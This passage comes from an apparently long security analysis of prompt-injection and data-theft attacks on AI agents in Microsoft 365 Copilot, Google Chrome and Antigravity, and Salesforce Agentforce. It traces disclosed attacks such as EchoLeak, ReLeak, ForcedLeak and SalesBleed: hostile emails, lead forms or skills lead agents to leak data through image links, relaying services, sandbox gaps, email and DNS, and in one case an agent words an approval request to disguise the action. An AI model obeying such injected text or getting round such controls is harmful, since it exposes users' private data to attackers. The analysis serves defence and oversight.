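Removing either condition completely would defeat the purpose of the product, because an office assistant needs the employee's files and much of what people want summarised comes from customers and suppliers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) points out that Copilot works as the signed-in user, so a successful injection against an executive could have serious consequences.

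### What Microsoft blocks

Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier that looks for injected instructions. This is a probabilistic control.

The rules on outgoing data are deterministic. A filter removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the employee sees them. It treats images the same way because loading one can also leak data.

If an image gets past the filter, the browser applies the web page's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images and other material. The browser refuses to request an image from any other domain.

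Copilot can also write and run Python programs with a feature called code interpreter. The programs run in a virtual machine that Microsoft deletes after the session. According to Microsoft, these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic". This is stricter than Claude chat on individual plans, where the container can contact a list of approved domains by default. If Microsoft's rule worked as described, it would stop programs from sending data out, which is one part of the trifecta.

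Microsoft sets these protections, and they are on by default.

### EchoLeak and the trusted address that passed data on

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, built EchoLeak, an attack that got past the classifier, the link filter and the content security policy, and reported it to Microsoft. The attack needed only one email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot put private information in the address of an image, and the browser loaded the image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything.

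According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the classifier first missed the email because the message read like ordinary business instructions to an employee. The link filter then recognised one way of writing a link but missed another that worked just as well.

The content security policy blocked requests to the attacker's own domain, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside page for any requester. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server with the private data still in the URL.

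The browser applied its rule correctly, but the rule limited only where the browser could connect, not where a Microsoft server would connect next. Claude Cowork's approved domain list had a similar weakness because it allowed connections to a trusted service that would accept data on an attacker's behalf.

Microsoft had partly fixed the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May, about four months after the report. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

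Ravia argues that the underlying fault is broader than any of these gaps, and is that an email from outside the company can direct the model to information inside it. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it, but experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the model might still obey marked text if it is written in the right style. Reddy and Gujral also propose access rules based on where each piece of text came from, which looks more promising because ordinary software could enforce them.

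### Two disclosures about Copilot Cowork

When Aim Labs found EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send an email by itself. Copilot Cowork can, so its safety also depends on when it has to ask the user first.

In May 2026, researchers disclosed that Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. An email can contain an image stored on an outside server, and a mail program may request that image when it displays the message. An approval rule that considers only the recipient does not cover this request.

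A month later, PromptArmor found that a more basic rule could fail. Cowork runs its programs in a sandbox that is supposed to block network access, but *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a program could still reach an outside server.

In the demonstration, an employee asked Cowork to check two documents for inconsistencies, using a skill found online. A skill is a package of instructions for an agent, and in Cowork it can include up to 20 other files, some of which may be programs. One program in this skill produced a genuine report on the documents, but it also fetched commands from the researchers' server, ran them and sent back the results.

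This gave an attacker much more than EchoLeak, which could send out only what would fit in a web address. With a two-way connection, the attacker could look through the employee's Outlook mail, read a promising thread in full and then search elsewhere. The attacker could also reach SharePoint files, data from connected plugins and the session's chat history. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but programs already running in the background continued.

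A prompt injection could have used the same gap, but with a malicious skill the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the employee has already asked Cowork to run the program. Willison raised the same concern about malicious packages in Claude Code.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August, eight weeks later.

### ReLeak's three routes

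The team that found EchoLeak is now Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and the injection classifier stopped none of them.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Press accounts don't date each report separately, so the repair times below are ranges.

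| Route out | Rule that failed | Repaired | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program run by code interpreter | The sandbox's block on network traffic | 17 September | 4 to 7 weeks |
| A file that Copilot created | No effective rule on links inside the file | 11 November | 12 to 15 weeks |
| An image loaded through Bing | The limit on where images may load from | 15 November | 12 to 16 weeks |

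Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each repair. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026), from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, gives the same three dates and the same routes. So does AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a BleepingComputer article. All three accounts appear to draw on Cato's findings, so they aren't independent tests of the attacks.

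**Code interpreter.** The researchers got around the virtual machine's network block and sent data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft had stated that no traffic could leave the machine. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use code interpreter, but according to SecurityLab, nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

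**Created files.** Copilot can save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. An injected instruction could make it save one containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in Cato's tests they requested the link, sending the data out, between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. The employee didn't have to open the file. A content security policy couldn't have blocked the request, because it governs the employee's browser and the request came from Microsoft's servers.

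The browser requested an image from Bing, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. EchoLeak used Teams in a similar way. Bing was already on Copilot's list of permitted image domains when Ravia published the list in 2025. SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis found earlier in 2026, had also sent data through Bing, although it needed the employee to click once. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak worked despite the additional safeguards in Microsoft's business search.

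Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair criticism of the general approach, though not of every fix. Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported, but Copilot had meanwhile gained new abilities, and one of them, creating files, opened a route that rules for chat answers didn't cover. The Bing route is harder to excuse, because EchoLeak had already shown that a permitted Microsoft service could pass data to someone else.

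Attackers may also find such gaps with less effort in future. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

A gap in a fixed rule is easier to close permanently than a gap in a classifier, but a vendor that relies on rules for outbound requests has to check every service that might make one, including its own.

### Repairs that customers could not make

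Microsoft fixed both EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This means no company stays exposed because it forgot to update, but customers can't speed up the repair. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

Customers couldn't have known they were exposed to EchoLeak or ReLeak, because the researchers waited until the flaws were fixed before publishing. This is the usual practice, since publishing earlier would help attackers. A company using Copilot in March 2025 had no public warning of a flaw that Microsoft had known about since January. One of the ReLeak routes stayed open for at least 12 weeks after Cato reported it, and during that time nobody outside Cato and Microsoft would have had reason to take precautions against it.

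Microsoft was therefore responsible for these faults. Customers could reduce the damage only if they had already limited what Copilot could read.

### Excluding email from outside the company

Administrators can now stop Copilot from reading external email, but the control is still in preview and off by default. It is part of Microsoft's data loss prevention policies, which restrict what people and software can do with certain information.

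Microsoft planned a control of this kind before EchoLeak became public. Ferreira, in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)*, reproduces an April 2025 roadmap entry for "deterministic protection" against injections from unfamiliar domains, due in June 2025. It is unclear what became of that plan, although Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's EchoLeak repairs included some options to restrict external messages. The present control reached preview in June 2026, and Microsoft (2026) has since postponed its general release from January 2027 to June 2027.

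The rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's list of accepted domains. If the domain isn't on the list, Copilot can't find the message, summarise it or use it in an answer. The employee can still read the message in the inbox. The rule also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same question may produce a different answer once the rule is on.

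This reduces exposure to untrusted content but doesn't eliminate it. Hostile text can still arrive on a web page, in a downloaded document, or in an internal email that an attacker sends from a colleague's compromised account. A forwarded message would probably get through too, because the colleague who forwards it becomes the sender.

The rule would remove much of Copilot's value for employees such as salespeople whose work consists largely of email from customers. It also treats messages from a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 account, even when Microsoft's settings link the two. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives.

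Administrators have much weaker control over web pages. Since July 2026 they have been able to exclude up to 1,000 domains from the web material Copilot draws on, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That may keep unreliable sites out of Copilot's answers, but an attacker can get around the exclusion by registering another domain.

### File permissions and oversharing

Microsoft tells customers they can control access to data through the permissions they set. Copilot can't open a file that the employee using it isn't allowed to open, even if it receives an injected instruction to do so.

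Employees can often open far more files than they need, a problem administrators call oversharing. Suppose someone in human resources saves a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site that all staff can read. Nobody notices for years because nobody has a reason to browse there. But Copilot searches the site whenever someone asks a relevant question, so an attacker who reaches any employee's Copilot may be able to get the spreadsheet.

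Correcting permissions is slow, because someone has to decide who needs each site, but it protects against leaks by any route. It also works for Copilot Cowork, because Cowork acts with the employee's permissions too. Correcting permissions doesn't protect the files an employee needs. A finance director needs to read the accounts, so the director's Copilot can read them too.

### Labels that keep files from Copilot

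An administrator can write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using the contents of files with certain sensitivity labels, such as "highly confidential", in its answers. Employees with permission can still open those files. Labeling files without writing such a policy doesn't restrict Copilot in this way.

Microsoft introduced this kind of policy in November 2024. It later extended the policy to labelled email, with a preview in June 2025 and a general release planned for August. The extension covers only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), so older confidential messages need other protection.

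The policy is a fixed rule, but it protects only what somebody has labelled. It also stops Copilot from helping with the labelled documents. That may be a minor loss for merger plans or medical records, since relatively few people work on them.

Two other policies restrict what Copilot does when a prompt contains chosen types of sensitive information, such as a social security number. They are easy to mistake for protection against this kind of theft. The first makes Copilot refuse the prompt. Microsoft supplies a default version in simulation mode, which lets an administrator see what the policy would catch before enforcing it. The second, which Microsoft describes as a preview, lets Copilot answer but prevents it from searching the web.

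Both policies examine the prompt, so they can stop an employee from pasting a customer's card number into a question that Copilot then sends to a search engine. But in an attack like EchoLeak, the employee's question may be harmless, and the private data comes from an email or file that Copilot retrieves afterwards.

### Plugins and skills

Customers also have to decide which plugins and skills to trust. A plugin connects Cowork to another service, which adds to the data an attacker could reach. A skill can contain a program written by a stranger. PromptArmor notes that employees often upload skills they find online and can share them with colleagues, so a bad skill chosen by one person may spread through a department.

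Someone has to read the programs that come with a skill, because trying it out is not an adequate check. The malicious skill in PromptArmor's demonstration did the job it advertised, so an employee who tested it would have seen a useful report. A company without the staff to read the programs could limit employees to skills written in-house, but if it relies on a written policy, the protection depends on employees following it.

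### What would have limited each loss

The customer's controls would have helped more in some of the four disclosures than in others. Microsoft's notice about the external email rule mentions Copilot and Copilot Chat but not Cowork, so administrators should test whether the rule also applies in Cowork. They should also test the label policies there.

| Disclosure | Narrower file permissions | Label policy | Excluding external email | Vetting skills |
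|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Smaller loss | Smaller loss for labelled files; not yet available for email | Current control not yet available | No effect |
| Cowork's emails to the user's own inbox | Smaller loss | Smaller loss if Cowork follows the policy | Preview began a month later | Useful only if the hostile text came in a skill |
| Cowork sandbox bypass | Smaller loss | Smaller loss if Cowork follows the policy | No effect on a malicious skill | Would have stopped the demonstrated attack |
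| ReLeak | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Should have stopped an attack from an outside address | No effect |

Customers could probably have prevented only one of the email attacks described here, ReLeak. The external email rule was in preview before Cato reported the flaws, and each ReLeak attack needed Copilot to retrieve the attacker's message. A company that had turned the rule on for its executives would have protected them from an outside sender while Microsoft fixed the flaws. Other employees would have depended on permissions and labels, which could limit what an attacker stole but not prevent the theft.

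After a disclosure, administrators can search employees' stored Copilot conversations, according to Microsoft's privacy documentation. For EchoLeak, they could look for answers containing unfamiliar web addresses. This search would be less useful for ReLeak's code interpreter route, because a program sent the data directly and the answer might have looked normal.

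## Google's agents in Chrome and Antigravity

Google restricts outbound data much more tightly in Chrome than in Antigravity, its coding tool. Chrome's auto browse feature, which uses the Gemini model to carry out tasks on websites, has restrictions built into the browser. Antigravity offers comparable restrictions, but most of those that would stop data from leaving are off by default.

Both products can meet all three conditions for data theft. Auto browse works in the user's own browser, where the user may be signed in to email or a bank. It reads pages that strangers wrote and can type into them. Antigravity can read source code and credentials, open web pages, and run commands that contact outside servers.

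### Which sites auto browse may use

A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a page on one site from reading data on another, so a shopping site can't read the webmail open in the next tab. An agent that works in both tabs can carry the data across. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington test of seven browsers with agents, run in January and February. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read another site's data. The result is only weak evidence about Chrome's design in particular, but it shows the problem Google had to solve.

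*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's solution. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists of origins (roughly, websites). The agent may read sites on the first list, and may both read and act on sites on the second, for instance by clicking or typing. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model. If a page contains an ad from an unlisted site, the model never receives the ad, so any instructions hidden in it have no effect.

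The lists restrict all three parts of the trifecta by limiting which accounts the agent can access, which untrusted content it reads and where it can send what it has read.

Google's first version tracked only the list of sites the agent could both read and act on. Parker's wording doesn't make clear whether that list also included sites the agent only needed to read, which would have let it type into more sites than it needed to, or whether the agent could read any site.

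### A fixed rule with a list that a model writes

Chrome's own code enforces the lists, but a model decides which sites go on them. When the planning model, which reads the web pages, proposes visiting a new site, a second model judges whether that site is relevant to the user's task. The second model doesn't see the web pages, so an attacker can't address it directly, but an attacker may have influenced the proposal it sees.

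How much this weakens the rule depends on the task. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of hotels, and a hostile review tells the agent to copy a message from the user's email to the attacker's site. For the attack to work, the second model would have to wrongly accept both webmail and the attacker's site as relevant to comparing hotels. If the user had asked the agent to find the travel dates in an email first, webmail would already be on the list, and the model would only have to wrongly accept the attacker's site. An attacker could make that mistake more likely by making the site look like a hotel's.

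The private details could get past the lists without any mistake if the task already includes a site where strangers can read what the agent posts. An injected instruction could tell the agent to put the details in a public review on the hotel site, and Chrome's other checks would have to stop it.

Because the model chooses which sites go on the list, the fixed rule becomes partly probabilistic. A list is still better than none, since a compromised agent can't reach every account in the browser and the attacker is limited to the few sites that fit the task.

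A separate rule covers web addresses and involves no model. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public address. This rule closely resembles ChatGPT's known-address rule and leaves the same small leak.

The rule doesn't cover text the agent types into a page. A web page can send each keystroke to its server before anyone presses a button, so once an attacker's site is on the list of sites the agent may act on, the agent can leak data just by typing there.

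### Checking actions and asking the user

Google calls the model that reviews the agent's actions the User Alignment Critic. The critic receives a description of each proposed action, but not the web content behind it, and vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool results from its reviewer for the same reason and has the same drawback.

After a veto, the critic sends the planning model feedback on what was wrong so that it can make a new plan. This helps when the agent has made an error, but if an attacker controls the planning model, the same feedback could help it phrase the next attempt more convincingly. The planning model can hand the task back to the user after repeated failures, but Parker doesn't say how many.

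While the critic checks actions, a classifier scans each page for injected instructions and can stop the agent from acting on them. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

Chrome also asks for the user's approval before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, or signs in with Google Password Manager. The model never gets direct access to the stored passwords. Google makes a weaker promise about purchases, messages and other consequential actions, saying that the agent "will try to pause" first. The software has to recognise that an action is consequential, and it may not treat a few words typed into a search box as a message.

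| Safeguard in Chrome | What does the work | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of permitted sites | Chrome enforces them; a model chooses the sites | Mixed |
| Check on addresses the model writes | A comparison with known public addresses | Deterministic |
| Approval before sensitive sites | A fixed list, then the user | Deterministic trigger |
| Approval before using a saved password | The sign-in request, then the user | Apparently a deterministic trigger |
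| Approval before purchases and messages | Rules and models, then the user | Partly probabilistic |
| User Alignment Critic | A model that doesn't see web content | Probabilistic |
| Scan for injected instructions | A classifier | Probabilistic |

Google sets all of these itself, and it pays researchers up to $20,000 for showing a serious breach of the boundaries.

### Who controls auto browse

Individual users decide whether to give auto browse a task and whether to approve the steps that need confirmation. They can watch a log of its actions and stop it at any time. In October 2026 Google made the feature available to paying subscribers in India on desktop and Android. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that Google warns of web pages with instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

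Administrators have stronger controls. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three policies for auto browse: a general setting, a list of allowed addresses and a list of blocked ones. A company could use them, for example, to keep the agent away from its payroll system, whether or not a model classified that system as relevant.

In May 2026 that help page said auto browse was not yet available to managed users, meaning people whose browser or account is controlled by an organisation. A Google Cloud announcement says administrators can now turn it on by policy for eligible users of Workspace, Google's office suite. The two may differ because the rollout is gradual, and Google refers administrators to its Chrome Enterprise release notes for the current status.

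### The November 2025 disclosures about Antigravity

Google released Antigravity in November 2025, and within days researchers had shown several ways to steal data through it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer asks the agent for help with an integration guide found online. Hidden instructions in the guide cause the agent to collect credentials and code and send them to the researchers, even though two fixed rules should have prevented this.

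The first concerned private data. Programmers use a file called `.gitignore` to list files they don't want to share, often including the one that holds their passwords and access keys. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool couldn't open files on that list. The rule didn't cover the command line, so the agent used an ordinary command to print the file of passwords and keys.

The second rule limited which sites Antigravity's browser could visit. Google's default allowlist included webhook.site, a service where anyone can create a URL and see every request sent to it. The browser could therefore send the stolen data in the URL of a permitted request. Claude Cowork also leaked files through a permitted domain, but it needed that domain. It is harder to see why a coding agent would need webhook.site by default, although programmers do use such services for testing.

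Under the settings that Antigravity recommended to new users, the remaining safeguard was Gemini's judgement of when a command needed a person's approval. PromptArmor used those settings in its test and also turned on the browser tools, which this attack required. It found three other leaks that didn't need the browser tools.

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* showed the same month that cleaning up the allowlist would not have been enough. Data could also leave through a separate tool for reading web addresses, which the agent could use without approval, or through the chat window, which loaded images from outside servers. The agent could also use any tool on a connected MCP server without asking.

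In May 2025, Johann Rehberger had reported the two leaks to the makers of Windsurf, the coding tool on which Google based Antigravity. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the Windsurf code and released its own version with the flaws still in it.

### Why Google listed the leaks as known issues

After the first reports, Google published a list of known issues in Antigravity and said it was working on fixes. Researchers who reported such leaks got no reward. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes one reply in which Google called an injection flaw expected behaviour, a known issue and out of scope. The known issue Google cited, data leaving through images, was somewhat different from the reported flaw.

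This follows from two general policies. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI bounty programme excludes prompt injection altogether.

The policy makes some sense, since a company that paid for each new wording of an injection would keep paying for the same discovery. But it groups leaks by how an attack begins, and these attacks succeeded because of faults in ordinary software. Google could have removed a site from a list, or stopped the chat window from loading outside images, without improving the model. Rehberger called the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes".

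The policy also affected how soon the public found out. PromptArmor published its findings without reporting them to Google first, because Google had already acknowledged the risk. Antigravity's users therefore learned of the danger within days, but so did attackers, and no fix was in place. Microsoft's customers, by contrast, heard about EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it.

Google responded differently to a flaw in Antigravity's Secure Mode, an optional setting meant to restrict what the agent can run. The security company Pillar Security found a type of tool call that bypassed the restriction. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Google also pays for breaches of Chrome's boundaries. It seems to reward researchers when a protection it has promised fails, and it promised very little protection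 under Antigravity's default settings.

### What had changed by mid-2026

Google added a sandbox for terminal commands to Antigravity, first on macOS, and left it off by default. DeepakNess, in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, quotes Google's description of the sandbox as an environment with "limited file system and network access", enforced by the operating system.

When it is on, the sandbox partly restores the protection for ignored files that was missing in November 2025. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that sandboxed commands can't open anything listed in the project's main `.gitignore` file. The user also found that the sandbox overlooked `.gitignore` files in subfolders, and that the block stopped legitimate programs the project needed, which gives developers a reason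 to turn the sandbox off.

The evidence on the allowlist is weaker. Agentpedia, a third-party site with Antigravity guides, said in an update about March 2026 research that webhook.site was still on the default list.

About seven months after Google acknowledged the image leak, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 17 June 2026) showed that Antigravity's chat window could still send an access key to an outside server by loading an image.

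In their test, the agent asked for permission but described the action as creating a harmless-sounding debugging aid. It showed neither the command nor the destination, and the user approved it. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval request protects people only if it shows the real command and destination. A request worded by the model is a probabilistic control, because whoever has misled the model can also influence the wording.

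It is unclear whether Google's known-issues entry is still current in December 2026. Odson and Morris observed in June that vendors had begun to classify leaks of this kind as expected behaviour.

### Antigravity's current defaults

Individuals can use Antigravity with a personal Google account. Since August 2026, organisations have also been able to get it through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI subscription for businesses (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds Antigravity to Gemini Enterprise subscriptions*). The personal and business versions have different defaults, and the business default for commands is looser.

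Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the individual settings in the command-line version as of September 2026. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists the settings an administrator starts with.

| Setting | Individual, command-line version | Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the working folder | Blocked | Blocked |
| Running commands | Asks first | Runs without asking |
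| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| MCP servers | Asks before calls the user hasn't approved in advance | Off |
| Sites the browser agent may visit | Not among the settings shown | No sites blocked |
| JavaScript run by the browser agent | Not among the settings shown | Off |

For individuals, this is a clear improvement on November 2025. The software now asks before calling outside services and before running any command the user hasn't already approved. But a single startup option turns off every approval request, and Google's tutorial demonstrates it under the heading "Living dangerously".

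Under the business defaults, commands run on the developer's machine with no approval and no sandbox. Injected instructions could therefore make the agent send code from the working folder to any server the company's network lets it reach. The block on files outside that folder may protect less than it appears to, since a similar rule did not restrict command-line commands in 2025. Administrators should test whether a command can read a file outside the folder.

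Google's advice differs from its defaults. It tells administrators to have commands either wait for approval or run in the sandbox, and to limit the browser to a list of addresses. It recommends the sandbox for any project that involves untrusted code or web content, which would include most projects that use public software packages. Google's default is stricter for agents that run on its servers. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, a developer has to declare an allowlist before one of these agents can reach the public internet.

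### What an administrator can enforce

An administrator can set policies on files, commands, the sandbox, the browser and MCP servers for the whole organisation. These policies apply whichever model a developer selects. Someone with a personal account has no administrator, and relies on Google's defaults and on reading each request.

The list of allowed addresses applies only to the browser agent, so a command can still contact a site that isn't on it. The browser setting is off by default, but it is unclear what "off" means. Google describes the setting as a way to "control external web access", so "off" could mean that the browser is unavailable or that nothing restricts it. Google's advice to turn the setting on and then add a list of addresses fits either reading.

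Turning on the sandbox may not block network access either. The forum user's settings included a separate switch that allowed network access from inside the sandbox. Agentpedia says that Antigravity's permissions for reading web addresses also determine which domains sandboxed commands can reach. Google's list of administrator settings includes a switch for the sandbox but not for its network access, so a company that needs certainty should block unwanted destinations at its own firewall.

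MCP servers are off until an administrator enables them, and the administrator can then restrict access to named servers. These controls don't fully apply in Android Studio and the JetBrains coding tools, which can add their own MCP tools. Google says its controls there work on a "best-effort basis".

None of the listed settings covers images that the chat window loads. If the leak that Odson and Morris demonstrated has not been fixed, an organisation could follow all of Google's advice and still lose an access key that way. A firewall that allows only approved destinations would block a request to the attacker's own server. Keeping valuable credentials off the machines where Antigravity runs would limit what an attacker could steal by any route.

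## Agents inside business software: Salesforce Agentforce and Notion

Many sales departments use Salesforce as their customer database, and its Agentforce agents read those records, draft messages and take actions. Notion's agents work in a shared workspace for documents and databases. Neither vendor can remove access to private data, one part of the trifecta, because the agents exist to work with records a company already keeps. In September 2025, researchers reported that each product could leak data through a web address. Salesforce now checks addresses against a list that its customers help to maintain, while Notion asks a person about each unexpected address.

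### How strangers write in the sales database

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its public website. Each submission creates a record of a lead, or potential customer, in the customer database. Companies also use the forms at trade shows and in marketing campaigns.

Noma Labs, Noma Security's research team, examined the form as a route for prompt injection. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the team's report. The name, company and email fields accept only 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field accepts 42,000, enough for a long set of instructions.

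A company can't simply refuse this text, because it finds customers through enquiries from strangers. The text can also sit in the database for weeks until an employee asks the agent about that lead. By then it's part of an internal record, so the employee has less reason to think of it as something a stranger wrote.

*Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, lists incoming customer email and MCP server output as further sources of untrusted text. It finds no dedicated detector for injected instructions in the default configuration. Salesforce offers one in beta, which an administrator can turn on. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* warns that Salesforce appears to train AI on customer data when the detector is enabled. Agentforce therefore leaves exposure to untrusted content unrestricted by default, and the optional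 detector is probabilistic, so it can miss injected instructions.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In Noma's test, an employee asked Agentforce to look up a lead and draft a reply to the lead's questions. Instructions in the lead's description made the agent collect other leads' email addresses and put them in an image URL. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the addresses to the researchers' server.

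Salesforce already had a content security policy against this, so the attack needed a domain that the policy allowed. Noma found that one allowed domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired, and bought it for $5. In EchoLeak a permitted service had passed data on to someone else, whereas here the permitted domain had a new owner, which the browser had no way to check.

In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called the flaw a classic case of the lethal trifecta. Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 and considered the gap in the image rule essential for getting the data out.

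The list also allowed images from any address under `amazonaws.com`, where any Amazon customer can host files, so recovering the expired domain might not have been enough.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce recovered the domain and added a second rule on 8 September. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

### What Trusted URLs blocks

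The second rule applies Trusted URLs, an existing Salesforce feature, to the output of Salesforce's agents. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the services behind Agentforce will enforce the Trusted URLs list so that a prompt injection can't make them call or generate a malicious link.

According to PromptArmor, Agentforce Chat in the Salesforce web app replaces every untrusted web address with a fixed placeholder before displaying an answer. This covers images, ordinary links and addresses inside HTML and CSS, the code that controls a page's content and appearance. The browser therefore can't request the untrusted addresses, and the employee can't click them. The content security policy had restricted only what the browser loaded automatically.

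This deterministic control is on by default. It limits an agent's ability to send data out but doesn't eliminate it, because permitted domains remain available and the control doesn't cover everything the agent can do with its tools.

It also removes useful links. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that agents might lose links to feedback forms, outside documentation and knowledge bases until an administrator approved the domains. Administrators whose colleagues want the links restored have a reason to approve domains quickly, perhaps without checking them enough.

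### Who maintains the list

Salesforce and the customer each maintain part of the list of allowed addresses. The customer's entries appear on the Trusted URLs page in the settings. Editing them requires two powerful permissions, "Customize Application" and "Modify All Data", so ordinary employees normally can't add a domain. According to *CspTrustedSite*, a Salesforce reference page for developers, Salesforce also adds its own addresses to the browser policy and updates them regularly. These don't appear among the customer's entries.

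The domain in ForcedLeak was one of Salesforce's, so a customer could have reviewed every entry on its own page without finding the problem. Noma, however, could read the full list in the policy that Salesforce sends to the browser.

According to TechNadu, a customer can also approve a domain in an individual agent's instructions. A company that reviews only the central page could miss those approvals.

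Each trusted address applies throughout the customer's Salesforce organisation, so a careless entry affects more than one agent. According to Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, an older edition of the administrators' guide, an entry can include an asterisk to cover all of a domain's subdomains. New entries allow images by default, the guide says, and ForcedLeak sent data out by loading an image.

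Suppose a company uses a survey service that gives every customer a subdomain, and the administrator approves all the subdomains with a wildcard (*) instead of approving only the company's own. An attacker can then open an account with the same service and get an address that the rule accepts. If the attacker can see image requests sent to that address, the company has recreated the conditions for ForcedLeak.

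PromptArmor advises against asterisks for sites that host material from the public, and suggests turning off images for a domain unless the agent needs to display them. But if an administrator creates an entry through versions 50 to 58 of Salesforce's programming interface and leaves every type of content off, Salesforce turns images on. In version 49 and earlier, it turns on every type.

Even a precise entry may be broad in practice. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says that this newer agent removes addresses by default, and tells customers who connect Google Drive to add `docs.google.com`. Employees may need that entry for links to their own documents, but anyone with a Google account can publish a document or form on the same domain, and a list of domains can't separate the company's documents from everyone else's. An injected answer could therefore send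 an employee to a stranger's form that asks for customer details.

### Email and DNS as other ways out

A rule that restricts web addresses does not stop an agent from sending data by email. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, an attack in which the hostile text again came through a public lead form, but the agent sent the records out by email. Claw Times (2026) reports that Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for email actions. TechTarget notes criticism that relying on human confirmation undermines the autonomy customers want from an agent.

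The confirmation default may cover fewer actions than Salesforce's statement suggests. Adversa AI's profile says that confirmation is on for the email actions Salesforce supplies, but that customers have to turn it on for custom actions they configure. Unless they do, a custom action could send email without a person seeing it. The profile also says that Salesforce disputes whether PipeLeak was a platform fault. If it wasn't, the customer who built the action was responsible for the missing approval.

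A third disclosure, in September 2026, described SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer data through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). A computer looks up a domain name before it connects to a site, and the lookup for an attacker's domain can reach a server the attacker runs. The attacker can therefore receive data placed in the name even if no page opens. Removing web addresses from a displayed answer helps only if displaying the answer is what would trigger the lookup.

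三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity Labs found the SalesBleed weaknesses in Agentforce and that Salesforce has fixed them. The attack began with Web-to-Lead and needed no click. Attackers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, where colleagues might trust them more than an outside email.

All three attacks came in through a lead form, and each sent data out by a different route. Customers can reduce the data lost in a future attack by limiting what the agent can read. Adversa AI describes a mode in which an agent has its creator's permissions, whoever is using it, so an agent built by a senior manager could expose more than a salesperson's own account would. The company recommends read-only access unless a job requires more. Administrators can also turn on data masking, which replaces chosen details, such as phone numbers and passport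 numbers, with placeholders before the model receives them. This prevents the model from putting the real values into a web address or an email, but makes it less useful for tasks that depend on them.

### Notion's search tool

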